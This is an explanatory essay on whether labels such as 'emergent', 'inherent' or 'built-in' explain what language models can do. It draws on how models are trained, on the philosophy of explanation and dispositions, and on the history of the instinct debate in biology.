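# Whether labels like "emergent" or "built-in" explain what AI models can do

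## How a trained model comes to behave as it does

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, then on examples and exercises, rather than writing rules for tasks such as adding numbers or summarising a letter. They then test what it can do, and some of the results surprise them. People who try to explain a result often use a single word, saying that the ability *emerged*, the flaw is *inherent* or the skill was *built in*. Such a word is a label when someone uses it as if it explained the behaviour.

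Arithmetic is a stock example. The survey *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) reports that two-digit addition becomes apparent in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only in versions with more than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. People say that arithmetic "emerged with size", following *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The statement seems to explain why a larger model can add and a smaller one cannot, but *Emergence* (2025) recounts that critics have traced such jumps to the researchers' choice of metric.

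A second claim concerns hallucination, in which language models confidently state made-up facts. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, call it an "innate limitation". That seems to explain why hallucination has persisted despite so many attempts to remove it, since the fault would lie in the nature of language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

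The third claim is that reasoning was "already in the base model", meaning the model after it has learned to predict text and before any later training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two pieces of a base model's answer brought its performance close to that of a version with further training. If the ability was already there, that would seem to explain why a short period of later training could change so much. The claim is disputed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a case in which later training assembled procedures that the base model did not have in usable form.

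All three claims are about what training did to a model, or failed to do, so it helps to know what training consists of.

### From random numbers to a finished model

Language models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Before training, designers choose the model's architecture, which specifies the number of layers, how the units connect, and which operations they perform. Most current models use the transformer architecture, whose attention mechanism lets the model draw on other words in the passage when it processes each word. The architecture and weights together determine what the model computes, but training changes only the weights.

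The starting weights are usually random. The model can already take in a passage and output a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, but the probabilities are useless. Training requires a measure of how bad they are, called the loss. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word in the text is "sugar". If the model gave "sugar" the probability *p*, the loss on that word is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and about 10.8 if the model gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability. Researchers average the loss over many thousands of tokens.

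Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight *w*, the computer works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose by a tiny amount, and then it moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the calculation many thousands of times, each time with a fresh batch of text. The formula contains no term for grammar or arithmetic. If the text contains "23 + 45 = 68", any change to the weights that makes "68" more probable in that place will lower the loss on that example, whether the model ends up with a general method for adding or a large stock of memorised sums.

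This first long stage, pre-training, yields the base model, which continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer or produce a list of further questions, since such lists also occur in its training text. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by continuing gradient descent on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and the update makes the rewarded kind more probable. The scores may reflect people's preferences, or they may come from an automatic check when answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. An answer that the model never produces cannot earn a reward, which is one reason people disagree about what reinforcement learning can add. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), whether it teaches new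 abilities is still an open question.

Real training histories are a little messier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one from start to finish, for a model with 32 billion weights. The team pre-trained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then gave it a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. They then fine-tuned it on worked examples, tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and applied reinforcement learning. The whole run took about 56 days, 47 of them for the base model, on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, and they estimate that it cost $2.75 million. The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining text to prepare the model for the later stages. This matters for the third everyday claim, because any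 step-by-step reasoning found "already in the base model" of Olmo 3 would partly be a result of that choice.

### Checkpoints and seeds

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each checkpoint is a complete working model that researchers can load, test, or train further, and whose internals they can inspect. Developers also record the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces another model with the same design, training data, and training procedure.

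Much of the research on training uses Pythia, a family of small and medium-sized open models built for this purpose. Each run has 154 checkpoints. One precedes any training, ten more come at doubling intervals up to step 512, and the rest follow every thousand steps up to step 143,000, so coverage is densest early in training, when the model is likely to change fastest. The developers at first trained each model only once because, according to *Pythia* (2023), 25 seeds would have cost roughly $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine runs for each of five model sizes, with about 7,000 new checkpoints.

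With a model's saved checkpoints and training data, a researcher can return to the one saved just before an ability appeared, remove one kind of text from the remaining data, and see whether the ability still develops. She can also repeat the run with ten different random seeds. If the ability appears at about the same step in all ten, a lucky set of starting weights is not the reason. Biologists can rarely run experiments like these. They can raise littermates under different conditions, but they cannot return a grown animal to its state at three weeks and raise it again with one thing changed.

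Researchers must also decide whether the differences between seeds need explaining. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges AI researchers to study training itself, point out that averaging over seeds implicitly treats those differences as noise. Sometimes they are what a researcher wants to understand.

Records of how models were trained are often incomplete. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed social bias through checkpoints from every training stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The two larger models had no single sequence of checkpoints to follow, because the developers had merged several parallel midtraining runs into one set of weights, so the study used one run to represent the rest. Outsiders can learn far less about most models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 entries for models with downloadable weights and found that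 only 14 came with enough code and data, or information about them, to support reproduction. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is at the open end, with its data, code and major intermediate checkpoints all public. The leading commercial models are at the other end, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how most of the advanced ones were developed. Experiments on training histories therefore mostly concern small or openly documented models, and applying their findings to the largest systems requires further argument.

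### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, while a tendency is what it is inclined to do when it could do otherwise. Researchers who measure tendencies usually call them propensities, as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive arrangement, and do so whenever age and gender play no part, but assign people badly when they do because it favours one group.

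The two also behave differently as quantities. For a capability, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a standard formula from the theory of testing:

*P*(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's level of ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A higher θ never lowers the chance of success. With a tendency, too much can reduce that chance as much as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. The result is a curve that rises and then falls, with success likely only within a limited range. Suppose a system that tends to choose red must pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a fairly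 strong preference for red and still choose correctly.

Researchers tested six families of models and found that tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The researchers had induced these tendencies by deliberately pushing each model in one direction or the other. The result is good evidence that tendencies can be measured separately from capabilities, but it doesn't show how ordinary training gives a model its tendencies.

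Capabilities are easy to confuse with tendencies, and the difference matters for labels. Adding two numbers is a capability, while inventing a date when "I don't know" was available is at least partly a tendency. A model that starts to reason in steps after reinforcement learning may have gained a capability or begun to use regularly one that it seldom used before, and the appearance of the behaviour is not enough to tell which.

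### How a model computes something, and why it came to

How a model computes a behaviour is a separate question from why it came to compute it. We can answer the first by examining the finished weights to find which parts of the network carry the relevant information and how disabling them changes the output. Answering the second requires an account of training, including the data, the loss, the starting weights and the order of events. Ethologists have kept these questions apart since 1963, when Niko Tinbergen listed mechanism and development among four questions to ask about anything an animal does. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the list to AI and classes datasets, training methods and architecture as part of development.

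In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' internal representations with human judgements of how closely the meanings are related. The models began to separate the senses around training step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens. At about the same time, certain attention heads in the smallest model (components that draw information from one word to another) started attending to the word that distinguishes the senses, "marinated" or "friendly". To test whether these heads contributed to the ability, the researchers disabled them at each checkpoint. Performance fell further than when they disabled heads at random, but disabling the heads made no difference early in training, before the model had the ability. Even later in training,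 the ability was only partly lost, especially in the larger model, where several heads seem to do overlapping work. The layer holding the most important heads also varied between models trained with different random seeds.

This explains a fair part of how the ability works and when it appeared. It does not yet explain why training produced those heads, or why it did so at that point. Finding out would require changing the training and observing the result. Qin and colleagues did this in a 2024 experiment, described by Biderman and colleagues, that varied the syntactic complexity of the training text. They found that the text's composition determined whether a model learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts.

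Biderman and colleagues think that asking how a model developed is more scientific than asking why a finished model gave a particular output, which they regard as useful but limited. That ranking is debatable, because past training affects what a model does today only through its weights. A complete description of how the weights produce an output would therefore explain it without any history. But nobody has such a description for a large model, and partial ones can mislead. Researchers once hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to only one class of input. These neurons seemed important when researchers looked only at the finished network, but later work found that they harmed performance, and then that they were leftovers from early training.

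The everyday claims about arithmetic, hallucination and reasoning all sound like explanations of why a behaviour developed. People say that an ability emerged, that a flaw is inherent or that a skill was already built in. Such a label may explain why the model behaves as it does, or it may only stand in for an account of training that nobody has yet supplied. Which of these is true may depend on the label and on how carefully it is used. It also depends on what researchers find when they look for the cause in the data, the checkpoints and the seeds.

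## When a name explains and when it only names

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud and admit him to the profession. The phrase has been a byword for failed explanation ever since. Pascal made similar jokes in the same century about the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attractive virtue" of a hook, although *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012) points out that he was far from rejecting causal powers altogether. Critics have since made the same objection to "instinct" in biology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made it to "emergence".

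### The charge of circularity

Step by step, the charge runs as follows:

1. "Dormitive virtue" means a power to bring about sleep. The effect is all there is to the definition.
2. If we define a thing only by its effect, that thing cannot be what produces the effect.
3. So the candidate has named no cause, and his answer amounts to "opium causes sleep because it causes sleep".

In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor collects early versions of the complaint. Locke thought that talk of faculties amounted to saying that something able to digest performs digestion. Malebranche observed that philosophers credited fire with a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening things.

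Something we define by its effect can still be the cause of that effect. We define "the burglar" as whoever committed the burglary, and the burglar did commit it. "The burglar did it" correctly names the cause but gives a detective no new information. Likewise, the charge shows that the candidate's answer is uninformative, but not that opium contains nothing that causes sleep.

A critic can repair the argument by asking what the virtue is. Taylor says the explanation is either circular or mysterious. It is circular if the virtue is only the fact that opium reliably induces sleep, because the answer then repeats the question. If the virtue is some further thing inside the opium, the explanation is mysterious, because the candidate has told us only what that thing does.

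### What the answer does tell us

A defender can accept all this and still find some content in the answer. It attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings, so it rules out that people slept because they expected to, or because doctors gave opium at bedtime. It also works better for some questions than for others. Taylor compares "opium reliably induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue" with the explanation that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. Philosophers object much less to the statement about Laura, which identifies a real difference between the two women.

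The philosophy of dispositions makes the defence more exact. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out a refinement by David Lewis. Roughly, an object is disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if it has some intrinsic property *B* such that *C* and *B* would together cause *M*. On this view, someone who says "opium has a dormitive virtue" claims that opium has some intrinsic property *B* that helps cause sleep when the drug is taken. The speaker doesn't say what *B* is, but the claim could be false, and anyone who believes it has a reason to look for *B*.

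The American philosopher Charles Peirce defended the grammar of the answer as well. According to *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue* (Legg, 1999), he thought the kind of abstraction Molière mocked was a crucial step in much ordinary inference. Once "opium puts people to sleep" has become "there is a power in opium", people can ask whether the power survives boiling or can be extracted. The word "gene" began similarly. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 for whatever in the germ cells accounted for inherited traits. He deliberately left open what genes were made of, which biologists took decades to find out.

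Opium itself is the best example in defence of such names. The German apothecary Friedrich Sertürner began working on opium extracts in 1804, and *Morphinan Alkaloids and Their Transformations* records that he named his first crude preparation *principium somniferum*, the sleep-making principle. The name matched the candidate's answer, but it referred to a substance he had extracted. He went on to isolate morphine. Fairbanks and Peterson (2023) report in *The opioid receptor* that chemists established morphine's formula in 1847 and its structure in 1925. In the early 1970s, researchers identified the receptor in nervous tissue using naloxone, a drug that binds tightly to the same sites as morphine and blocks its action. We can now say that morphine resembles peptides that the body makes and binds to their receptors in the brain.

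The search also began to correct the description of the effect. When Sertürner gave his extract to dogs, they vomited, convulsed and became sleepy, but according to *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics*, they did not sleep.

In the case of theriac, the same kind of talk never led to an explanation. Nero's physician Andromachus devised this medicine in the first century as an antidote to poison, using 64 ingredients, including opium. People later took it for plague, malaria and much else, and trusted its "sovereign virtues". Fairbanks and Peterson report that when a batch failed, people blamed poor manufacture. Cities began preparing it in public, and inspectors checked the ingredients. In 1745 the English physician William Heberden attacked the mixture for having no clear rationale and for delivering unpredictable doses of opium. It disappeared from the London pharmacopoeia,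 the official list of medicines, soon afterwards, but the French one still included it in 1884.

"Virtue" was an equally vague word in both cases, but Sertürner treated the power as something he might separate from the rest of the opium and test by itself. The believers in theriac had an excuse for every failure, so they would not have accepted any result as evidence that the virtue was missing. Even in Sertürner's case, the word may have contributed little. Fairbanks and Peterson attribute the long search mainly to the wish for a painkiller without opium's dangers, and chemists could have looked for an active ingredient without a Latin name for its power. The history supports only the modest claim that a name for an unknown cause is worth having if people use it to look for the cause and are prepared not to find it.

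Dispositional essentialists hold that the basic properties of physics are dispositions with no further *B* behind them, so an explanation in terms of a disposition can be the final one. That may be right about electric charge, but opium and language models have parts, and there is more to find out about both. Taylor herself argues that whether such an explanation is enough depends partly on context, and that a medical question usually calls for the mechanism, partly because knowing it lets doctors intervene.

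### Three accounts of explanation and three tests

Philosophers disagree about what explanation is in general, but three of their accounts yield tests that anyone can apply to a label.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises. In their deductive-nomological model, these premises include statements of the particular conditions and at least one general law that the deduction needs. For example, a metal rod grew longer because metals expand when heated and someone heated this rod. Saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue does not meet this standard. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the general premise, that whatever has a dormitive virtue causes sleep, is a definition and not a law of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that a good explanation could have been used beforehand to predict the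 event, and nobody can predict from a definition alone what opium will do.

The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. If the sun stands at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The laws of optics let us deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the height from the shadow, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten metres tall. James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* explains this asymmetry. He holds that we explain something by showing what would have happened if things had been different. On his view, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, where an intervention is a change to *X* that affects *Y* only by way of *X*. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but using a lower lamp to lengthen the shadow does not change the pole's height.

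Other philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, start from the question an explanation answers. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Each contrast calls for a different answer. A statement that seems to explain a fact in general often has no bearing on why that fact holds rather than a specific alternative.

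Each account gives a test:

- *Contrast test*: a statement passes if it gives a reason why this happened and not some stated alternative.
- *Intervention test*: a statement passes if it names something whose change would change the behaviour. The thing must be identifiable apart from the behaviour, or the test is trivial, since taking away opium's power to cause sleep and stopping it from causing sleep are the same change.
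- *Prediction test*: a statement passes if it implies, in advance, something that could turn out false.

AI researchers have drawn on the same accounts. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) adopts the deductive-nomological model for explaining trained networks and, in doing so, sets aside historical explanations. This would exclude most questions about training. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires explanations of a network's inner workings to be causal and falsifiable, which is close to requiring the intervention and prediction tests. It also counts an appeal to general laws as a merit.

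Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives an example in which a user asks a language model for the sum of 23 and 34, and it outputs 57. All three tests can be applied to the statement "it gave 57 because it was adding the two numbers".

The statement passes the contrast test because it gives a reason for the model to output 57 rather than 58, namely that 57 is the sum. It also competes with other explanations of the same output. Harding and Sharadin imagine one user who has first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, and another who has asked for a random number between 50 and 60. In both cases the model may well produce 57 without adding anything.

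The intervention test distinguishes these accounts. If the model was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer to 58, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should leave it at 57. A model following the instruction to output 57 will still give 57 after the first change. A model picking numbers at random will often change its answer after the second.

The statement implies that the model will get other sums right, including sums that never occurred in its training text. A random choice among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 would be right about once in eleven times, and three times in a row about once in 1,331. If the model had memorised its sums, it should do much worse on new ones. Someone can write down these predictions before testing the model and then find that they are wrong.

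So the statement explains the answer, but not how the network adds or why training produced a network that adds, because it is only about one output.

### Capability as a disposition

People more often say that a model answered correctly because it has the capability to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "capability" among the words philosophers have used for dispositions, along with "power", the word Molière's joke was about.

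Recent technical work often defines capability by what a model does or would do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "a regularity in model behavior" that shows up across groups of similar test questions. Harding and Sharadin give a fuller analysis, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up. They hold, in brief, that a model has a capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

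Harding and Sharadin arrive at this definition by asking what it has to get right, using the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so success must be reliable. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but almost no capabilities. A model's failure under one prompt does not show that it lacks a capability, just as a mistake in a badly lit room would not show that Kevin lacks his skill. Success must also not be a coincidence. If Kevin has memorised the label of every vase in the test, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. They cite a study of the language model BERT, which scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that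 shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples built to defeat them.

Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds across many questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. The clause about explanation replaces "trying", and Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has intentions. They check whether an output is directed at the task by changing the input. In the addition example, an output counts as an attempt at a sum if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Evaluators discard outputs that fail this check and measure success on the rest.

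The definition handles some puzzling cases well. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile even though it would not break if struck, and philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Similarly, training on human preferences may leave a model able to write hate speech but make it far less likely to try. The definition has more difficulty with training that worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment based on which actions are practically available to the model. They also concede that behaviour alone may not settle what an output was directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the network.

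Suppose a capability is a disposition, so that "this model has the capability to add" means that, under suitable conditions, it reliably gets sums right when it attempts them. If someone asks why the model does this, "because it has the capability to add" only restates the fact. No experiment could change the capability without changing the model's reliable success under those conditions, or the reverse, because they are the same thing. A more careful definition of the capability does not help, because the more accurately it describes the success, the more completely the answer repeats the question.

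The word can still explain other things. Handfield, in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, gives the example of a measurement that was wrong because the metal instrument expanded in the heat. The metal's disposition to expand does not explain why it expands, but it helps explain the bad measurement. Similarly, a model's capability to add can help explain why a shop's accounts were correct, or why the model could solve a word problem in which addition was one step. It can also explain a single correct answer by ruling out luck, much as the dormitive virtue did in the case of Laura and Sarah.

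The strongest case for the word comes from measurement. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that performance becomes predictable once evaluators separate a system's level of capability from the difficulty of each task. In the formula they use, with the sharpness *a* set to 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 27 per cent chance. Evaluators can estimate a model's ability on one set of questions and find on the next set that the estimate was wrong, so a claim about a capability level passes the prediction test. It also explains a contrast, because it gives a reason why the model answered the easy question and not the hard one.

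An ability score does not pass the intervention test as an account of the ability itself. The score is an estimate from past answers. Raising the underlying ability requires changing something else, such as the weights or the training data, and the score doesn't show which. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* cites sources, including the EU's code of practice for AI, to support treating tendencies as constructs that both explain and predict what AI systems do. For both tendencies and capabilities, the evidence for prediction is much stronger than the evidence for explanation. Still, a low score can show where to look. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* uses weak groups of questions as a step between a model's failures and changes to its training data. Those changes and their effects, rather than the score, could show why the model was weak.

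### Three grades

Statements that use a label can do three quite different amounts of work, and each deserves its own name.

A statement is an *empty label* if it fails all three tests, either because the word only restates the behaviour or because the people who use it excuse every failure. For example, "Opium reliably causes sleep because of its dormitive virtue" is an empty label if "dormitive virtue" only means that opium causes sleep.

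A *marker of a kind of cause* rules out at least one stated alternative and could turn out to be false, but it does not identify what would have to change for the behaviour to change. Two examples are "something in the opium, not the patient's expectations, causes sleep" and "something in this model's weights, not the wording of the prompt, accounts for its correct sums". Someone who offers a marker as the whole explanation is using it as a placeholder.

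An *explanation* passes all three tests for the question at hand. The account of morphine and its receptors passes because it gives a reason why opium causes drowsiness and most plant juices do not, it implies that a drug that blocks the receptors will reverse the effect, and it could have been proved wrong when researchers tried such drugs.

The grade applies to a statement as an answer to a particular question, not to a word such as "capability". "The model has the capability to add" is an empty label if the question is why the model reliably adds, but a marker if the question is why its high score was not luck. To explain the ability, a researcher would have to find the parts of the network that do the adding, or the training that produced them, and show that changing them changes the model's sums.

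## Instinct and innateness in biology

Biologists and psychologists have argued since Darwin's time over whether "instinct" explains what animals do. The word usually means a complex, useful act that an animal performs without having learned it, such as a bird's first migration. The English theologian William Paley defined instinct as a propensity "prior to experience and independent of instruction", and held that God had implanted it. Darwin attributed such acts to natural selection, and partly to habits he believed animals could inherit. The word "innate" has since largely replaced "instinct", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) treats both words as names for the same cluster of properties.

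The word "instinct" was popular long before anyone agreed on its meaning. In 1895 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan complained that some authorities considered instincts unconscious while others considered consciousness their defining feature. William James counted about forty human instincts, including an impulse to conceal love affairs. Between 1900 and 1920, American and English authors published more than 600 books and articles on the subject, with lists of anywhere from two to 110 human instincts.

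### The revolt against instinct

In *Are There Any Instincts?*, a paper he read to the American Psychological Association in December 1919, Dunlap blamed the confusion on two different ways of grouping behaviour. One is by physiology, so that an infant's sucking, for example, is a definite set of muscle movements and glandular changes triggered by a definite stimulus. Dunlap did not deny that such instincts exist. But most authors grouped behaviour by its results, so that "pugnacity" meant any movements that end in a fight.

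Dunlap compared grouping acts by their results to a filing system, which is convenient as long as nobody mistakes the headings for discoveries. Chasing a deer and pursuing a mate can involve the same exertions, so one act can belong under several headings. Whether there is a "moral instinct" depends on whether the author classifies some effects as moral. Yet psychologists drew conclusions from their headings. One posited a pugnacious instinct and inferred from it that war would always be necessary.

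Saying that people fight because they have a pugnacious instinct explains nothing if the instinct is only the sum of the tendencies that lead to fighting. The label can still do harm if people infer from it that war is inevitable. That inference assumes that nothing could change those tendencies, and the label is not evidence for that.

Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese psychologist trained at Berkeley, called the theory of instinct "finished psychology" because researchers who had declared an act instinctive stopped looking for the early experiences that might have produced it. In 1922 he used the question they had neglected as the title of a paper, "How are our instincts acquired?"

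Kuo at first accepted that animals inherit a few simple units of action. When critics replied that these were instincts under another name, he rejected those too. By 1929 he argued that to show a behaviour is hereditary, a scientist would have to identify a fixed pattern of behaviour, the nerves and muscles that produce it, and the germ cells responsible for those nerves and muscles. Nobody could do this, and embryologists had found that germ cells never act independently of their surroundings. Kuo concluded that the idea of a hereditary trait served no scientific purpose.

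Kuo went too far in rejecting heredity, and few psychologists followed him. No behaviour comes from heredity alone, but animals of different descent can behave differently even when raised in the same conditions. His question was still a good one, because it applies even to an animal whose behaviour depends heavily on its ancestry. The critics' attacks and the rise of behaviourism, which offered testable explanations of behaviour based on learning, drove instinct out of American psychology.

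### Lorenz, Tinbergen and the deprivation experiment

In Europe, the Austrian Konrad Lorenz and the Dutchman Niko Tinbergen revived the concept of instinct. They founded ethology, the biological study of behaviour, and their central idea was the fixed action pattern. Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* describes their best-known example. When an egg has rolled out of the nest, a greylag goose reaches out, hooks it with her bill and draws it back in. Every greylag goose makes the same movements every time, and an egg-like object outside the nest is enough to trigger them. Similarly, the sight of a male's red belly triggers courtship in a female stickleback, a small fish.

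Dunlap's objection does not apply to these patterns, because ethologists identified them by the form of the movements and the stimulus that triggers them. This let them compare a courtship display across bird species as anatomists compare a bone. Kohn (2024) explains that such comparisons needed behaviour that did not depend on experience, since two species might otherwise behave alike only because they had learned similar things. Brigandt (2005), in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, notes that Lorenz held instinctive patterns to be rigid and unaffected by experience, contrary to nearly all earlier and contemporary opinion.

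To tell whether a behaviour was innate or learned, ethologists relied on the deprivation experiment, in which they raised an animal without the chance to learn the behaviour and then tested whether it could perform it. Douglas Spalding had pioneered the method in the nineteenth century. He kept young swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings, and they flew shortly after he released them. In the 1920s Leonard Carmichael kept salamander embryos in a drug that prevented them from moving. Once it wore off, they reportedly swam just like undrugged animals. Lorenz pointed to mallards, which develop their courtship behaviour even when they grow up in isolation. Ariew (1996) summarises the principle behind Lorenz's reasoning as "what is not learned is innate".

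Researchers who called a bird's song "innate" were making a testable prediction that a bird raised without hearing its own species would still sing it. The prediction fails in many species, because young males must hear adults to learn the song.

### What the experiment leaves open

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the most influential criticism of Lorenz in 1953. He accepted that inexperienced animals perform stereotyped acts typical of their species, but disputed that this showed the acts were innate. He argued that a fertilised egg contains no behaviour, even in hidden form. At each stage, the organism's existing structures and activities interact with its surroundings, and behaviour develops through a long series of these interactions, which the label "innate" leaves out.

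Lehrman's example was the pecking of newly hatched chicks, which appears to be unlearned. Kuo had traced it to the embryo, whose heartbeat makes its head bob in the egg, and he took pecking to be an after-effect of that movement. If he was right, a chick that hatches and lives alone has still had the relevant experience, because isolation can't remove the effect of its own heartbeat.

In a deprivation experiment, an experimenter removes one factor, such as the song of other birds, to see whether a behaviour still appears. If it does, she has shown that this factor was not needed. She has not shown which of the remaining factors were, and she cannot remove them all, because an animal without food, warmth or air would die. She can therefore say that the bird does not need to hear the song, but she cannot call the song innate without qualification.

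Lehrman's point about the experiment holds whether or not Kuo was right about chicks, and mallard ducklings provide a better-documented case. They recognise the call of adult mallards soon after hatching. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, describe Gilbert Gottlieb's finding that ducklings do this better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, even though those calls are in many ways unlike the adult one. To discover this, a researcher had to suspect that a duckling's own calls mattered, because keeping it away from adult mallards would never have revealed the effect.

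### Four questions about one behaviour

Tinbergen largely accepted the criticism. In 1963 he called the word "innate", as applied to behaviour, "heuristically harmful", meaning that it misdirects research, and wrote that the result of a deprivation experiment can "only be formulated correctly in negative terms". According to Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, Tinbergen also accepted much of the criticism of his own earlier model, which described instinct as a built-in system of motivation that worked rather like a hydraulic machine.

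In the same paper he set out his four questions. According to Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010), he took three of them from Julian Huxley and added the question of development. Applied to the goose and her egg, they are:

- *Mechanism*: what is it about the egg that sets off the movements, and how do her nerves and muscles produce them?
- *Development*: how did this goose, which began as an egg herself, come to have the pattern, and which experiences did she need?
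- *Function*: how does retrieving eggs help geese to survive and reproduce?
- *Evolution*: from what earlier behaviour did the pattern arise, and how does it differ in related species?

Each of Tinbergen's four questions needs its own evidence. Field observations of how many eggs geese save are evidence about function, but they could not show whether a gosling has to practise the behaviour. In Tinbergen's scheme, every behaviour has both an evolutionary and a developmental explanation. Lorenz had thought in the 1930s that innate traits have only an evolutionary explanation and acquired traits only a developmental one. Calling a behaviour an instinct had seemed to explain how it develops, but the evidence was often about its function or evolution.

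### Lorenz's reply

In a book of 1965, Lorenz gave up the claim that behaviour itself is innate. All behaviour, he now agreed, needs an environment in which to develop. But he thought that the critics had ignored the most surprising fact about instincts, which is how well they suit the world. If pecking is only an after-effect of a heartbeat, it is a lucky accident that pecking is also how chicks feed. His new argument starts from this fit:

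1. Instinctive behaviour fits particular facts about an animal's surroundings. Male sticklebacks attack things that are red underneath, and their rivals have red bellies.
2. So specific a fit is very unlikely to be an accident. Something connected with the fact must have shaped the behaviour.
3. Only two processes can do this. Either the individual learns the fact, or natural selection has favoured ancestors whose behaviour happened to suit it.
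4. A male that has grown up without seeing another male has had no chance to learn the colour of his rivals. He needed oxygen, food and ordinary visual experience to develop at all, but none of these could have taught him that rivals are red.
5. If he attacks red things anyway, the fit must come from selection.

Lorenz described the fit between an animal and its environment as information, in the sense that a key's shape contains information about a lock. A person who works with her hands gets calluses where her skin rubs, so her calluses reflect her own experience. Ostriches are born with calluses at the pressure points on their legs, before they have felt any pressure there. Lorenz argued that this match must come from their ancestors. The information is therefore innate, while the whole behaviour usually draws on both the animal's ancestry and its own experience.

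This turns Lehrman's point about deprivation experiments to Lorenz's advantage. Lorenz only needs to rule out the particular experience that could have taught the animal to fit its behavior to its environment, and a negative result is enough for that. He doesn't need to show that the animal developed without any experience, which would be impossible.

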